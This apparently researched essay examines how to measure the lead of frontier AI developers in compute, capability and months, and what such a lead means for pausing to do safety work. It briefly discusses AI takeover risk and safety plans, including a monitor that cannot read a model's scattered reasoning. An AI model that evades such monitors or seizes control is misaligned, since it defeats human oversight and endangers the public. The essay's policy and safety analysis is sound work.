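# Measuring the lead of frontier AI developers and what it yields

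## What a lead is and why it is measured

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A lead is any advantage one such developer holds over the next. It can be in compute (more or better chips), talent (more of the people who know how to train large models), capability (a model that scores higher on the same tests on the same date) or time (a level of performance that the leader reached some months before its rival). These leads do not always go together, so saying that a company "is ahead" means little without specifying the kind of lead.

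In late 2026 the best-known American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which makes Grok and now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks spending and progress in AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, and OpenAI spent even more.

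### How developers make a frontier model

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the network reads a huge body of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). After every batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Later stages turn this text predictor into a usable product. Developers train it on examples of good answers. They also have it attempt tasks, such as programming problems, and reinforce the behaviour that scores highly.

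All of this takes compute, a word that people in the field use both for the chips a developer can use and for the number of operations spent on a task. The unit for the second sense is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common approximation puts the compute for pre-training at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. A network with 100 billion weights that reads 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (Many current models use only part of their weights for any one token, and then N counts only that part.)

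The training run that produces a released model is the most visible part of the work but accounts for a small share of the cost. Before a developer commits months of chip time to one large run, its researchers do many smaller ones, some of which are known in the industry as "derisking runs", to find out which data, designs and settings work at scale. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that about $500 million, roughly a tenth, went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and synthetic data, which is training text that models generate. The estimate covers one company in one year, and companies rarely disclose how they divide their chips, but Epoch AI has since found a similar pattern at other developers.

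Serving customers is the third use competing for the chips. Every chatbot answer takes some computation, called inference. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research item spread over several years in the accounts. Inference was just under a third of that total. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites a higher estimate, 44%. In the same article, Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimates that a hundredfold increase in the size of a pre-training run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. He thinks this would have been irresponsible for a company with customers to serve and experiments to run.

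A developer's stock of chips and the size of its largest training run are therefore separate measurements. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used to multiply training compute by about 100 with each whole-number generation of its GPT models. GPT-5 broke that pattern and took less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI was not short of chips, as its supply kept growing and its commitments for 2026 come to about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 compute budget.

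People use benchmarks to measure how good the resulting model is. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, exam questions, or faults in real software for the model to repair. The tester runs the model on the tasks and reports the share it gets right. These scores have well-known weaknesses. A benchmark stops separating the best models once they all solve nearly everything in it, a developer can tune a model to a famous test, and the same model may score differently with different tools or more time to work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces some of these problems by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model. Most statements about who is ahead, and by how many months, are based on scores of this kind.

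### Resources, position and results

A lead can be thought of as a chain from resources to position to results. Resources are compute and talent. Position is how many months a developer is ahead of the next one. Results include both capability, which is what the developer's models can do, and safety, which is how reliably those models do what the developer intends and how well the developer guards against their misuse or loss of control.

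Position and results overlap somewhat, since people work out a developer's position by comparing the capability of its models with that of its rivals' models. But position is always relative to another developer at a given date, so a company can make excellent progress all year and still lose its position because a rival made more.

A company can have resources without the position one would expect from them, so one link does not guarantee the next. SpaceX has built data centres very quickly. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX has changed its business model and now rents some of the capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google, which compete with SpaceX's own developer, xAI. Renting out chips may simply be good business, and it does not prove that xAI had no use for them. Still, anyone who ranked developers by the data centres they own would credit xAI with chips that its rivals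 are using.

The link can also fail in the other direction. DeepSeek came close behind OpenAI, at least on some benchmarks, with a fraction of the training compute. According to Epoch AI, one way companies with little compute manage this is by getting more capability out of each unit of it. A second way follows from the budget figures above. If most of a leader's spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from a publication, a new employee or the leader's own model can repeat the result for far less money. This spread of methods and capabilities from leader to follower is called diffusion, and it limits how much of a lead a given sum of money can buy.

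The link between a developer's position and safety is even weaker. Suppose a developer is six months ahead. It can use those months to build an even stronger model, win customers, or test and repair the model it already has. Being ahead does not determine which it chooses. Conversion means turning an advantage in resources or time into a result. A developer may be good at converting its advantage into capability but bad at converting it into safety.

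When a company's results disappoint, an outsider would also like to know why. The company may have had too few chips or too few good people, or it may have had plenty of both and wasted them through poor decisions or an unsuitable structure. In the second case, more money would do little to help. Historians have spent much longer studying the same question about armies that lost despite superior numbers and firms that failed despite having plenty of money.

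### Why people want the number

Some of the strongest interest in leads comes from people who worry about misalignment, the possibility that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The worst case they fear is an AI takeover, in which such systems gain control that humans cannot win back. A developer that shares this fear and finds something alarming in its newest model would want to stop and investigate. But if its rivals continue and overtake it, the most capable model in the world will belong to another developer, possibly a less careful one, and the pause will have achieved little. A lead in time would let the developer pause, at least for a while, without being overtaken.

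An older version of this idea came from people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that alignment will be very hard. They wanted at least one project working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches humans across most intellectual work) to be highly safety-conscious. It should also have such an advantage in resources, including unpublished ideas, that it could hope to reach AGI more than a year ahead of others, and it should keep its secrets well enough not to lose that lead at once.

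They thought this much time would be needed because they expected the first such team to discover faults that forced it to redesign or retrain large parts of its system. For example, the team might want an alarm that goes off when the system reasons about something forbidden, but find that the reasoning is scattered through the network in a form that no simple monitor can read. Or it might learn that outsiders can easily trick the system, and need many months to harden it. A few such problems in a row would use up a year. A more pessimistic view was that the team might have no workable idea for a repair and would spend its lead brainstorming.

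More recent plans assume less time. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts possible responses by the amount of political will and the time for safety work that comes with it. Plan A needs strong international cooperation, which would allow a slow, controlled transition with about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the United States government secures a lead of one to three years. Plan C relies on the leading company alone, which uses a lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment and then hands further work over to AI systems quickly and rather roughly. Plan D relies on a small team inside the company, with limited compute and little backing from management. In Plan E, there is hardly any dedicated effort, and the task is to create political will.

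Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, not based on a data set, but the difference between them shows how much he thinks depends on time and willingness together. He also concludes that most effort should go towards Plans C and D. In Plans A and B, governments would create the time by political means, whatever the current gap between companies. Plan C is possible only if the company already has that time as a lead over its competitors, which people can try to measure.

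A later and fuller version of Plan C widens the assumed lead to between 1 and 12 months and gives more detail on how to spend it. The company keeps improving its models until they are capable enough, in principle, to take over both AI research and the continuing work on safety. There it pauses. It uses up most of its lead on making sure that these models are trustworthy, and keeps a little in reserve, because the models will need time to proceed carefully once they are in charge. The argument for pausing late is that better models speed up safety research, so a month of lead buys more at that point than it would have bought earlier. On one guess, AI assistance will on average triple the pace of safety research in the stretch leading up to superhuman programming ability. At even that rate a six-month pause would hold eighteen months of work at the present pace. (The cost is that the company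 must first get through a period with capable models that it does not yet trust.)

The range from 1 to 12 months covers quite different situations, since a four-month redesign fits easily into a 12-month lead but not into a one-month lead. Even 12 months only just reaches the minimum set by the older demand. The later plan does not claim to be enough. It describes a misaligned takeover as arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows it, and it predicts that companies will do something less sensible in practice. It also defines the lead as the time until a rival overtakes a leader that has slowed down, which can differ from the time since the leader was where the rival is now.

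Having a lead is also different from being willing to use it to delay for safety. *What's the short timeline plan?* discusses the best advice for a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will accept a delay of at most three months. For such a company, a nine-month lead does no more for safety than a three-month one.

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) worries that people planning for AI safety too often imagine a responsible developer with a substantial lead. He instead considers a careless company where ten employees take misalignment seriously and have perhaps 3% of its compute. Some readers thought that share was too high, and one put it nearer 0.3%. His advice still depends on the size of the lead. If one careless company is clearly in front, more responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leader can adopt. If several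 companies are level, the concerned staff at a careless one should concentrate on preventing a disaster there, since others can do the publicly useful research.

The companies themselves may not know which of these situations they are in. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay says that a developer will struggle to tell when a rival is very far ahead, because the rival keeps some of its important capabilities private. That makes it harder for the company behind to yield, even if it is willing to. The commenter suggests that developers find ways to prove a lead without revealing how they got it, perhaps combined with enforceable promises to yield to a rival that proves its lead.

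Some people who worry about misalignment do not want any developer to have a long lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the forecasting scenario AI 2027, now argues for a verified agreement between the United States and China. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the proposal. The agreement would prohibit very rapid progress driven by automated AI research, so that AI far beyond human ability arrives around 2040 rather than within a few years. It would also let several companies in several countries reach comparable capability, and stop any single project from building an overwhelming lead. Time for safety would then come from the agreement, and a large gap between companies would be a danger, whereas under Plan C that gap is the only source of time.

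I think it is hard to choose between these positions, or even to say whether Plan C is available, without first answering two factual questions. How large is the lead in compute, talent, capability and time? And what does it yield in more capable models and in safer ones?

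## Capability gap, calendar lag and catch-up time

Plan C depends on how long a company could halt before a rival overtook it, but most published figures measure how long ago the leader had the rival's current capabilities. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023. This does not imply that Chinese developers would take exactly seven months to catch up if American developers stopped.

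*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) separates the two measures and works out how they relate. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower, but the definitions fit two companies just as well.

A developer's lead can be described in four ways. The *capability gap* is the difference between the leader's and the follower's capability on the same date, in points on some scale. The *calendar lag* is the time since the leader was at the follower's present capability. The *catch-up time* is the number of months the leader could halt and still remain ahead. *Keeping the lead* is a yes-or-no condition, which the leader meets if it is ahead at every moment until it reaches the end of the stretch that Gan models. That stretch runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

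Keeping the lead throughout is a stricter condition than finishing first. In one of Gan's simulations, both countries agree to pause for 36 months, but the follower secretly continues from the first day and overtakes the leader after 12 months. The original leader waits out the pause, restarts with far more compute than it had before, and still finishes first, at month 39.6.

### What happens when the leader halts

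In Gan's model the follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds *a* points a month. On top of that, diffusion closes a fixed share *d* of the remaining gap *G* each month, on the assumption that a follower far behind has more to copy than one close behind. The follower's speed is therefore

a + d × G.

Now suppose the leader halts. The gap shrinks at exactly the follower's speed, quickly at first and then more slowly as there is less left to copy. To find out when it reaches zero, it helps to add the constant a/d to the gap. The sum G + a/d shrinks by d × (G + a/d) a month, which is a constant share of itself, so it decays exponentially. If the gap was G₀ at the start of the halt, then after t months

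G(t) + a/d = (G₀ + a/d) × e^(−d × t).

The follower draws level when G(t) is zero. Let u stand for d × G₀ / a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Solving for t then gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / d,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The calendar lag depends on the months before the halt. If the follower was keeping pace, both sides were moving at a + d × G₀, so the leader had needed G₀ / (a + d × G₀) months to cover the distance between them. In terms of u, that is u / (d × (1 + u)). Dividing the catch-up time by this lag makes d cancel out:

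catch-up time / calendar lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

When u is close to zero, the follower relies almost entirely on its own research and the ratio is close to 1. The ratio grows without limit as diffusion becomes more important.

If the calendar lag is 6 months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the ratio is 2, and trial and error gives a u of about 3.9. Then d is ln(4.9) / 12, or about 0.133 a month. If the initial gap is 100 points, the follower initially gains 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. The remaining gap is 59 points after three months, 31 after six months and 12 after nine months.

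In this model, a six-month halt does not erase a six-month lead, because the follower slows down as it catches up. Its speed falls from 16.7 points a month to about 7.5 by month six, and it covers the last few points at little more than 3.4. If the leader restarts at month six at its old speed, the gap widens again because the follower has less to copy, and six months later the gap is back up to 69 points. So a pause does not permanently eliminate the gap, provided the leader can return to full speed.

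The calendar lag is a poor guide to the leader's position during the halt, because it keeps growing until the follower catches up. Six months into the halt, the follower has reached the level the leader was at 1.9 months before stopping, so the lag is 7.9 months, up from 6. Just before the follower draws level, the lag is almost 12 months, although the capability gap has nearly closed.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

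A leader could also keep advancing more slowly. If it moves at a steady v points a month, the gap changes by v − a − d × G each month and settles towards (v − a) / d. If v is at least as large as a, the follower never overtakes, because diffusion no longer helps it once the gap has closed and its own research is no faster than the leader's. If v is smaller than a, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches the end first.

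In the worked example, the leader's old speed is 16.7 points a month and the threshold is 3.4, so the leader could slow to about a fifth of its old speed without ever losing the lead. However, the catch-up time shrinks long before the leader's speed gets near the threshold. At half speed, the gap settles at about 37 points, which corresponds to a calendar lag of 4.5 months and a catch-up time of 6.8 months. A leader that then stopped altogether would have little more than half its original catch-up time.

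In Gan's full simulation, compute grows and better models speed up research. The threshold there is a minimum share of compute for capability research. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. Research speed rises only with the square root of research compute, so the leader can match that 13% with less than 2% of the research compute it uses at full speed. Full speed takes half of the leader's total compute, so the threshold is about 0.86% of the total. A leader that puts 0.5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety loses its lead after about 20 months. One that puts 0.85% into capability research just keeps its lead, reaching the end at month 46.9 as the follower draws level. By then it has no catch-up time left, so a leader can keep its lead and still have no time to respond to bad news.

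### Why catch-up time shrinks during a pause

The worked example treats the follower's own research speed as constant, but developers keep installing chips. Suppose the leader and follower agree to stop improving their models, and both comply. The capability gap stays fixed while the data centres keep growing. If the follower later breaks the agreement, it will have more compute than it had when the agreement began.

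Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles research speed. The follower's own research is then twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. Diffusion does not speed up, because the gap has not changed. A follower that breaks out at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. One that breaks out at month 12 needs 8.6 months, and one that breaks out at month 24 needs 5.7. The simple formula gives similar results. Doubling *a* in the worked example reduces the catch-up time to 8.2 months, and quadrupling it reduces the time to 5.1.

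Meanwhile, the calendar lag, taken literally, grows by a month every month and reaches 30 months after two years, although this is not a 30-month lead in the ordinary sense. The catch-up time determines how quickly the leader has to notice a breach. At the start, inspectors who commit to detecting cheating within a year would be barely quick enough. But if the follower starts cheating at month 12 and the inspectors find out ten months later, they have met their standard even though the follower has already been ahead for over a month.

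### Where the numbers come from

Gan describes the calibration behind these catch-up times as illustrative, and none of them is a measurement. Its key inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027. The group puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It says catching up would take longer because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. It does not show a calculation for either figure.

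Gan takes a lag of six months, the middle of that range, together with the catch-up time of a year, and works out how much diffusion would make the two consistent. In the full simulation, diffusion has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. The model implies this share. Nobody has measured it, and it changes a good deal with the judgements that go in, as the simple formula shows:

| Calendar lag | Catch-up time | u | Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Gap left after a halt as long as the lag |
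|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 15.8 | 94% | 35% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 3.9 | 80% | 31% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.4 | 58% | 24% |
| 6 months | 8 months | 0.8 | 45% | 20% |

The first three rows span the AI Futures Project's range. The last row assumes that its "approximately a year" should have been eight months, in which case diffusion supplies less than half of the follower's progress.

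The AI Futures Project judged the present lead, whereas Gan's model starts at a future moment when AI already automates machine-learning engineering, and the lead may have changed by then. Gan does check whether the result depends on the length of the modelled period. Doubling it from 18 to 36 months barely changes the catch-up time at month 24, which rises from 5.7 to 5.8 months. But this check holds both judgements fixed, so it doesn't test whether they are right. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same one-year figure as the limit on how long safety rules may delay a leader, but takes it from the same source, so it adds no independent support.

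A more practical difficulty is that the estimate concerns a whole country. If a single American company halts, its nearest rival is probably another American company, with similar compute and strong research of its own. Gan models such followers, always with the same six-month lag. When diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress, the catch-up time at the start of a pause is 7.6 months instead of 12. When diffusion supplies none and the follower keeps pace through its own research, the catch-up time is 6 months, equal to the lag. A follower with no diffusion but as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, because it has more chips than the leader had to make the same progress.

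Other companies would also keep advancing, and the follower could keep copying from them after the leader stopped. Gan's model leaves this out because it has only two parties. It therefore seems unwise for a single company to assume that it could halt for twice its calendar lag.

### When the leader accelerates

If the leader is speeding up, a constant lag in time means a growing gap in capability. On Gan's full-speed path, the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1 on the capability index and spends about 15 of them on the first half. If a follower travels the same path six months later, the gap grows about twelvefold, from 0.06 at month 0 to 0.10 at month 6, 0.20 at month 12 and 0.71 at month 18. By then the leader has reached the end, and the follower has covered less than a third of the distance.

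The six-month figure is still a reasonable starting point for a planner considering a pause, since this follower would need six more months to reach the leader's position. It is much less useful to someone worried about what the leader could do with its advantage. At month 0 the two sides have systems of almost the same ability, but at month 18 only the leader has AI that outperforms the best human scientists.

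The size of the capability gap, however, depends on the scale. Recent progress looks steady on the ECI but looks faster and faster when measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A follower with a constant lag could therefore face a constant gap on one scale and a widening gap on the other. The twelvefold growth above likewise depends on how Gan spaces the index between 0 and 1. Calendar lag does not have this problem, because stretching a scale does not change the date when the leader passed a given point.

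It is unclear whether the real frontier has begun to behave like this. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at a run of quick releases by Anthropic in early 2026 and thought it was too early to tell. The strongest sign of acceleration was a single model, Mythos, and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. The answer bears on a disagreement that RAND describes. On one view, rivals to an AGI leader will invest and imitate until its early advantage has eroded, and the main uncertainty is how fast methods spread. On the other, AGI may allow a leader to entrench its position permanently. A constant time lag between the leader and its rivals would not settle the disagreement, because the capability gap could be steady or widening rapidly.

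### When the follower needs a breakthrough of its own

The opposite problem arises with a follower that does hardly any original research, so that a is close to zero in the formulas. As long as the leader advances at a steady speed, such a follower trails it by about 1/d months, or about 7.5 months with the d of the worked example. To an outsider it looks like any other follower seven or eight months behind. But if the leader halted, this follower would never completely close the gap. A fifth of the gap would remain after one year and about 4% after two. Benchmarks would probably fail to distinguish the two models by then, so the follower would have caught up for practical purposes, but it could not overtake the leader.

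Some people in the industry think that Chinese developers are, or were, in roughly this position. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's chief executive Liang Wenfeng said that people often speak of a gap of one or two years between China and the United States, but that the real gap is between originality and imitation. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a similar point in a January 2026 CNBC interview. According to TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he thought the remaining gap was a matter of months. But Dataconomy also quotes him as saying that inventing something is "about 100 times harder" than copying it, and that he had not yet seen evidence of such invention from China.

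Neither man is a neutral observer, since Liang was explaining why his company did basic research while others built applications, and Hassabis leads a competitor. The factor of 100 is a figure of speech, not an estimate. DeepSeek's own work is a reason to doubt that *a* was ever zero. By the time of the interview, the company had designed a new version of attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, which cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the common design needed. Liang said that the idea came from a young researcher and that a team then spent months getting it to work.

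He also gave a more ordinary reason for slow progress. By his estimate, Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Half of that disadvantage came from model design and training, and half from less efficient use of data. A follower could make up for this inefficiency with more chips, but could not make up for a lack of original ideas that way, or at least not as directly. Followers with either problem might well show the same calendar lag.

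Progress that depends on a breakthrough does not come at a steady number of points a month either. A follower that needs a breakthrough may find it next month or in five years, so a single figure for its catch-up time conveys little of the wide range of possibilities. For a leader planning a pause, the early end of that range is what matters. The calendar lag does not help estimate the early end, because it measures only how long the follower took to match what the leader had already done.

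## Measuring a lead in months from benchmark scores

Researchers could observe a catch-up time only if a leader halted. A calendar lag is much easier to measure, since it requires only a list of models with their scores and release dates. But estimates from 2026 of how far open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) trail closed ones range from about three to ten months. These estimates use different tests and different definitions of catching up.

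### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Most of these estimates rely on the ECI, which, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, draws on 41 benchmarks. Models usually have scores on only some of them, so a plain average could rank a strong model with scores only on hard tests below a weak one with scores only on easy tests.

Schools have a similar problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows the solution, item response theory. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score on a benchmark is then

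score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))).

As an invented example, suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should get half the tasks right, a model at 150 should get 73% and a model at 130 should get 27%. The curve flattens far above the benchmark's difficulty, so models at 170 and 180 would score 95% and 98%. Their scores would be little help in telling which is better, although the two models are as far apart in capability as those at 140 and 150.

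The fitting procedure estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common, but models released in between have been tested on both older and newer benchmarks, so the procedure can place all of them on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, introduced the approach partly to track progress for longer than any single benchmark stays useful.

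The formula depends only on differences, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A score of 157 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it.

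New results also change old scores, because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole set. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the data behind a May 2026 analysis and 161.7 in the 1 September edition. The model had not changed, but the difference equals about two months of progress at the frontier. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in data from the turn of the year and is now slightly behind it. Taking the leader's score from one edition and the follower's from another can easily create or erase a lead of a month or two.

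### Two ways to turn points into months

The table has six models from Epoch AI's September edition. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, is the follower. Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, had the highest score when Kimi K3 came out.

| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
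| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 28 May | 157.7 | 155.6–159.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |

One method divides the gap in capability scores by the rate at which the frontier score rises. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 is 5.15 points. The same edition gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The lag is then 5.15 / 14 of a year, or 4.4 months. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, found a rate of about 15.5 points a year since April 2024, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. At that rate, the lag would be 4.0 months, with a range from 3.4 to 4.8.

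The speed has to come from the same period as the gap. Before April 2024, according to the same analysis, the frontier advanced by only about 8 points a year, so the same five-point gap would have taken nearly eight months to cover.

The other method is to find the date when the frontier first reached the follower's score. GPT-5.3 Codex scored below Kimi K3's 157.3, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored above it. GPT-5.4 Pro was released on 5 March and Kimi K3 on 16 July, 133 days later, so the lead is again 4.4 months.

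The close agreement is partly luck. Top scores rise in steps as new models are released, so a small change in the follower's score can change the measured lag a lot. If Kimi K3 had scored 1.3 points more, it would have passed GPT-5.4 Pro, and the lag would have dropped to 2.8 months. Dividing by the trend avoids these jumps but assumes the leader is on the trend line. Claude Fable 5 was about a point below the line by mid-July. Measured from the line, Kimi K3 was 5.1 months behind.

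The measured lag also depends on which company counts as the leader. OpenAI released the first model to pass Kimi K3's level. Anthropic first passed that level with Claude Opus 4.8, 49 days before Kimi K3's release. Moonshot AI was therefore 4.4 months behind the frontier but 1.6 months behind Anthropic, the company with the best model. Judging by release dates, Anthropic had gone from roughly Kimi K3's level to Claude Fable 5 in 12 days. If a company wants to know how long it has been ahead of a particular rival, the rival's lag behind the frontier may include progress that a different company made.

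The scores themselves also contain error. If the errors for Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 were independent, the gap of 5.15 points would have a 90% interval of roughly 1 to 9 points, or one to eight months at the trend. The true interval could be narrower because models share some sources of error, such as a badly estimated benchmark difficulty. Even so, saying that one particular model is "four months behind" another is much less precise than it sounds. Averages over many models and dates are more reliable, as long as the errors are not all in the same direction.

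### Lags of individual developers

The trend-line method works for any developer with a few scored models. The calculation takes the score of the developer's best model, finds the date when the trend line passed that score, and counts the months since. Applied to eight developers up to February 2026, with a trend of about 15 points a year, it gives these ranges:

| Developer | Smallest lag, months | Largest lag, months |
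|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 | 7.2 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 11.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Alibaba | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Mistral AI | 4.6 | 17.8 |
| Meta | 5.0 | 19.5 |

A negative lag means a model was better than the trend predicted for its date. OpenAI's lag was lowest in December 2024, when it released o1, but a few months earlier the company had been 5.7 months behind the trend.

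Much of the spread within each row comes from when developers release models. A developer's lag grows by a month for every month it releases nothing, then drops on the day it releases a better model. Meta's 19.5 months is an extreme case. In February 2026, its best model with a score was still Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025. The lag kept growing until Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Measured by the date method with the September scores, the lag was almost 19 months the day before the release and 4.6 months on release day.

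Meta's researchers had made those 14 months of progress gradually before the release. The earlier lag was real for anyone choosing among available models, but it exaggerated how far behind Meta was in its own laboratories. A single reading taken just before or just after a release can mislead in either direction, so an average over a year or more is a better guide to a developer's usual position.

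### American and Chinese models

Epoch AI estimates that American models have led Chinese ones by an average of seven months since 2023. For each day in that period, it took the best Chinese model's score and measured how long ago the best American score was last no higher. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was longest for GPT-4, released in March 2023, which no Chinese model matched until May 2024.

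The one-point allowance can change individual lags considerably. When Epoch AI did this analysis with data up to December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In the September 2026 edition, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 is the first to do so, 9.4 months after o3. But Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, is only 0.95 points below o3, so with the allowance it counts as equal and the lag is 6.7 months.

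Kimi K3 was the best Chinese model on the same edition's list, so the lag rose from 4.4 months on the day of its release to 5.9 months on 1 September 2026. Both are within the earlier range, and neither is evidence that the gap has disappeared or grown dramatically.

### Why eight points is more than four months

Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models covers much the same companies, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and frontier American models are closed. For January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. These results look inconsistent, because gaining 8 points should take 6.4 months at 15 points a year, or 6.9 months at 14 points a year.

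The definition of catching up explains this. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times, refitting the index each time, and counted an open model as plausibly level with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. This test is lenient, since an open model can pass it while probably being worse. The 8-point gap, by contrast, is simply the difference between the scores of the two best models on each day.

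Kimi K3's measured lag depends heavily on the test used. GPT-5.4 Pro scores 1.2 points higher than Kimi K3, but with independent errors, Kimi K3 would come out ahead in nearly 30% of refits, so the lenient test would treat the two as level. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 4.4 points higher than Kimi K3, which would come out ahead in only about 3% of refits. The lenient test would therefore measure the lag from GPT-5.5 Pro's release on 23 April, giving 2.8 months instead of 4.4.

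When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. That is close to what 8 points implies, and the small difference could come from the steps between releases. Six months therefore seems the fairer figure to compare with other estimates. The four-month figure measures only how far back one must go before the data can no longer show that the closed model was better.

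An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from October 2025, put the average lag at three months and the gap at about 7 points. It covered the period since January 2023, whereas the newer one covers five months of 2026. The increase is small, and the comparison is only weak evidence that the lead of closed models is growing.

### How the choice of tests changes the lag

The measured lag for the same model can differ greatly between indexes. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies the date method to the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. In June 2026 the best open model on that index was Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, which matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. On the ECI, GPT-5.4 scores over four points higher than GLM-5.2, and the first model to pass GLM-5.2's level was Gemini 3 Pro, released 6.9 months before GLM-5.2.

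The disagreement about DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, is larger still. Its lag is 2.2 months by the Artificial Analysis index, the smallest on record by that index, but 8.5 months by the September edition of the ECI. Both results use the same release dates and nearly the same rule, so the difference comes from how the two indices score the models.

One reason to doubt the shorter lags is that open models do better on public benchmarks than on private ones, whose questions the models' developers cannot see. A researcher can show this without an index by setting thresholds on a benchmark, for example every five percentage points, and counting the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed the following January, so each of those thresholds gives a lag of 4.3 months.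 In 2026, the lag is 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones.

The obvious explanation is that developers of open models train for the public tests, either deliberately or by failing to remove test questions from their training data. If so, the private results are closer to the truth, and the lag on ordinary work could be even longer. But private tests have two problems that could make the measured lag too long. Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the questions secret, and a faulty installation there can lower the score. OpenAI has also had access to some of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark counted as private, which may have helped closed models reach its thresholds early. It is hard to say how much of the four-month difference would remain after correcting for these problems.

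Lags are not always longest on private tests or short on unusual public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses 60 photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

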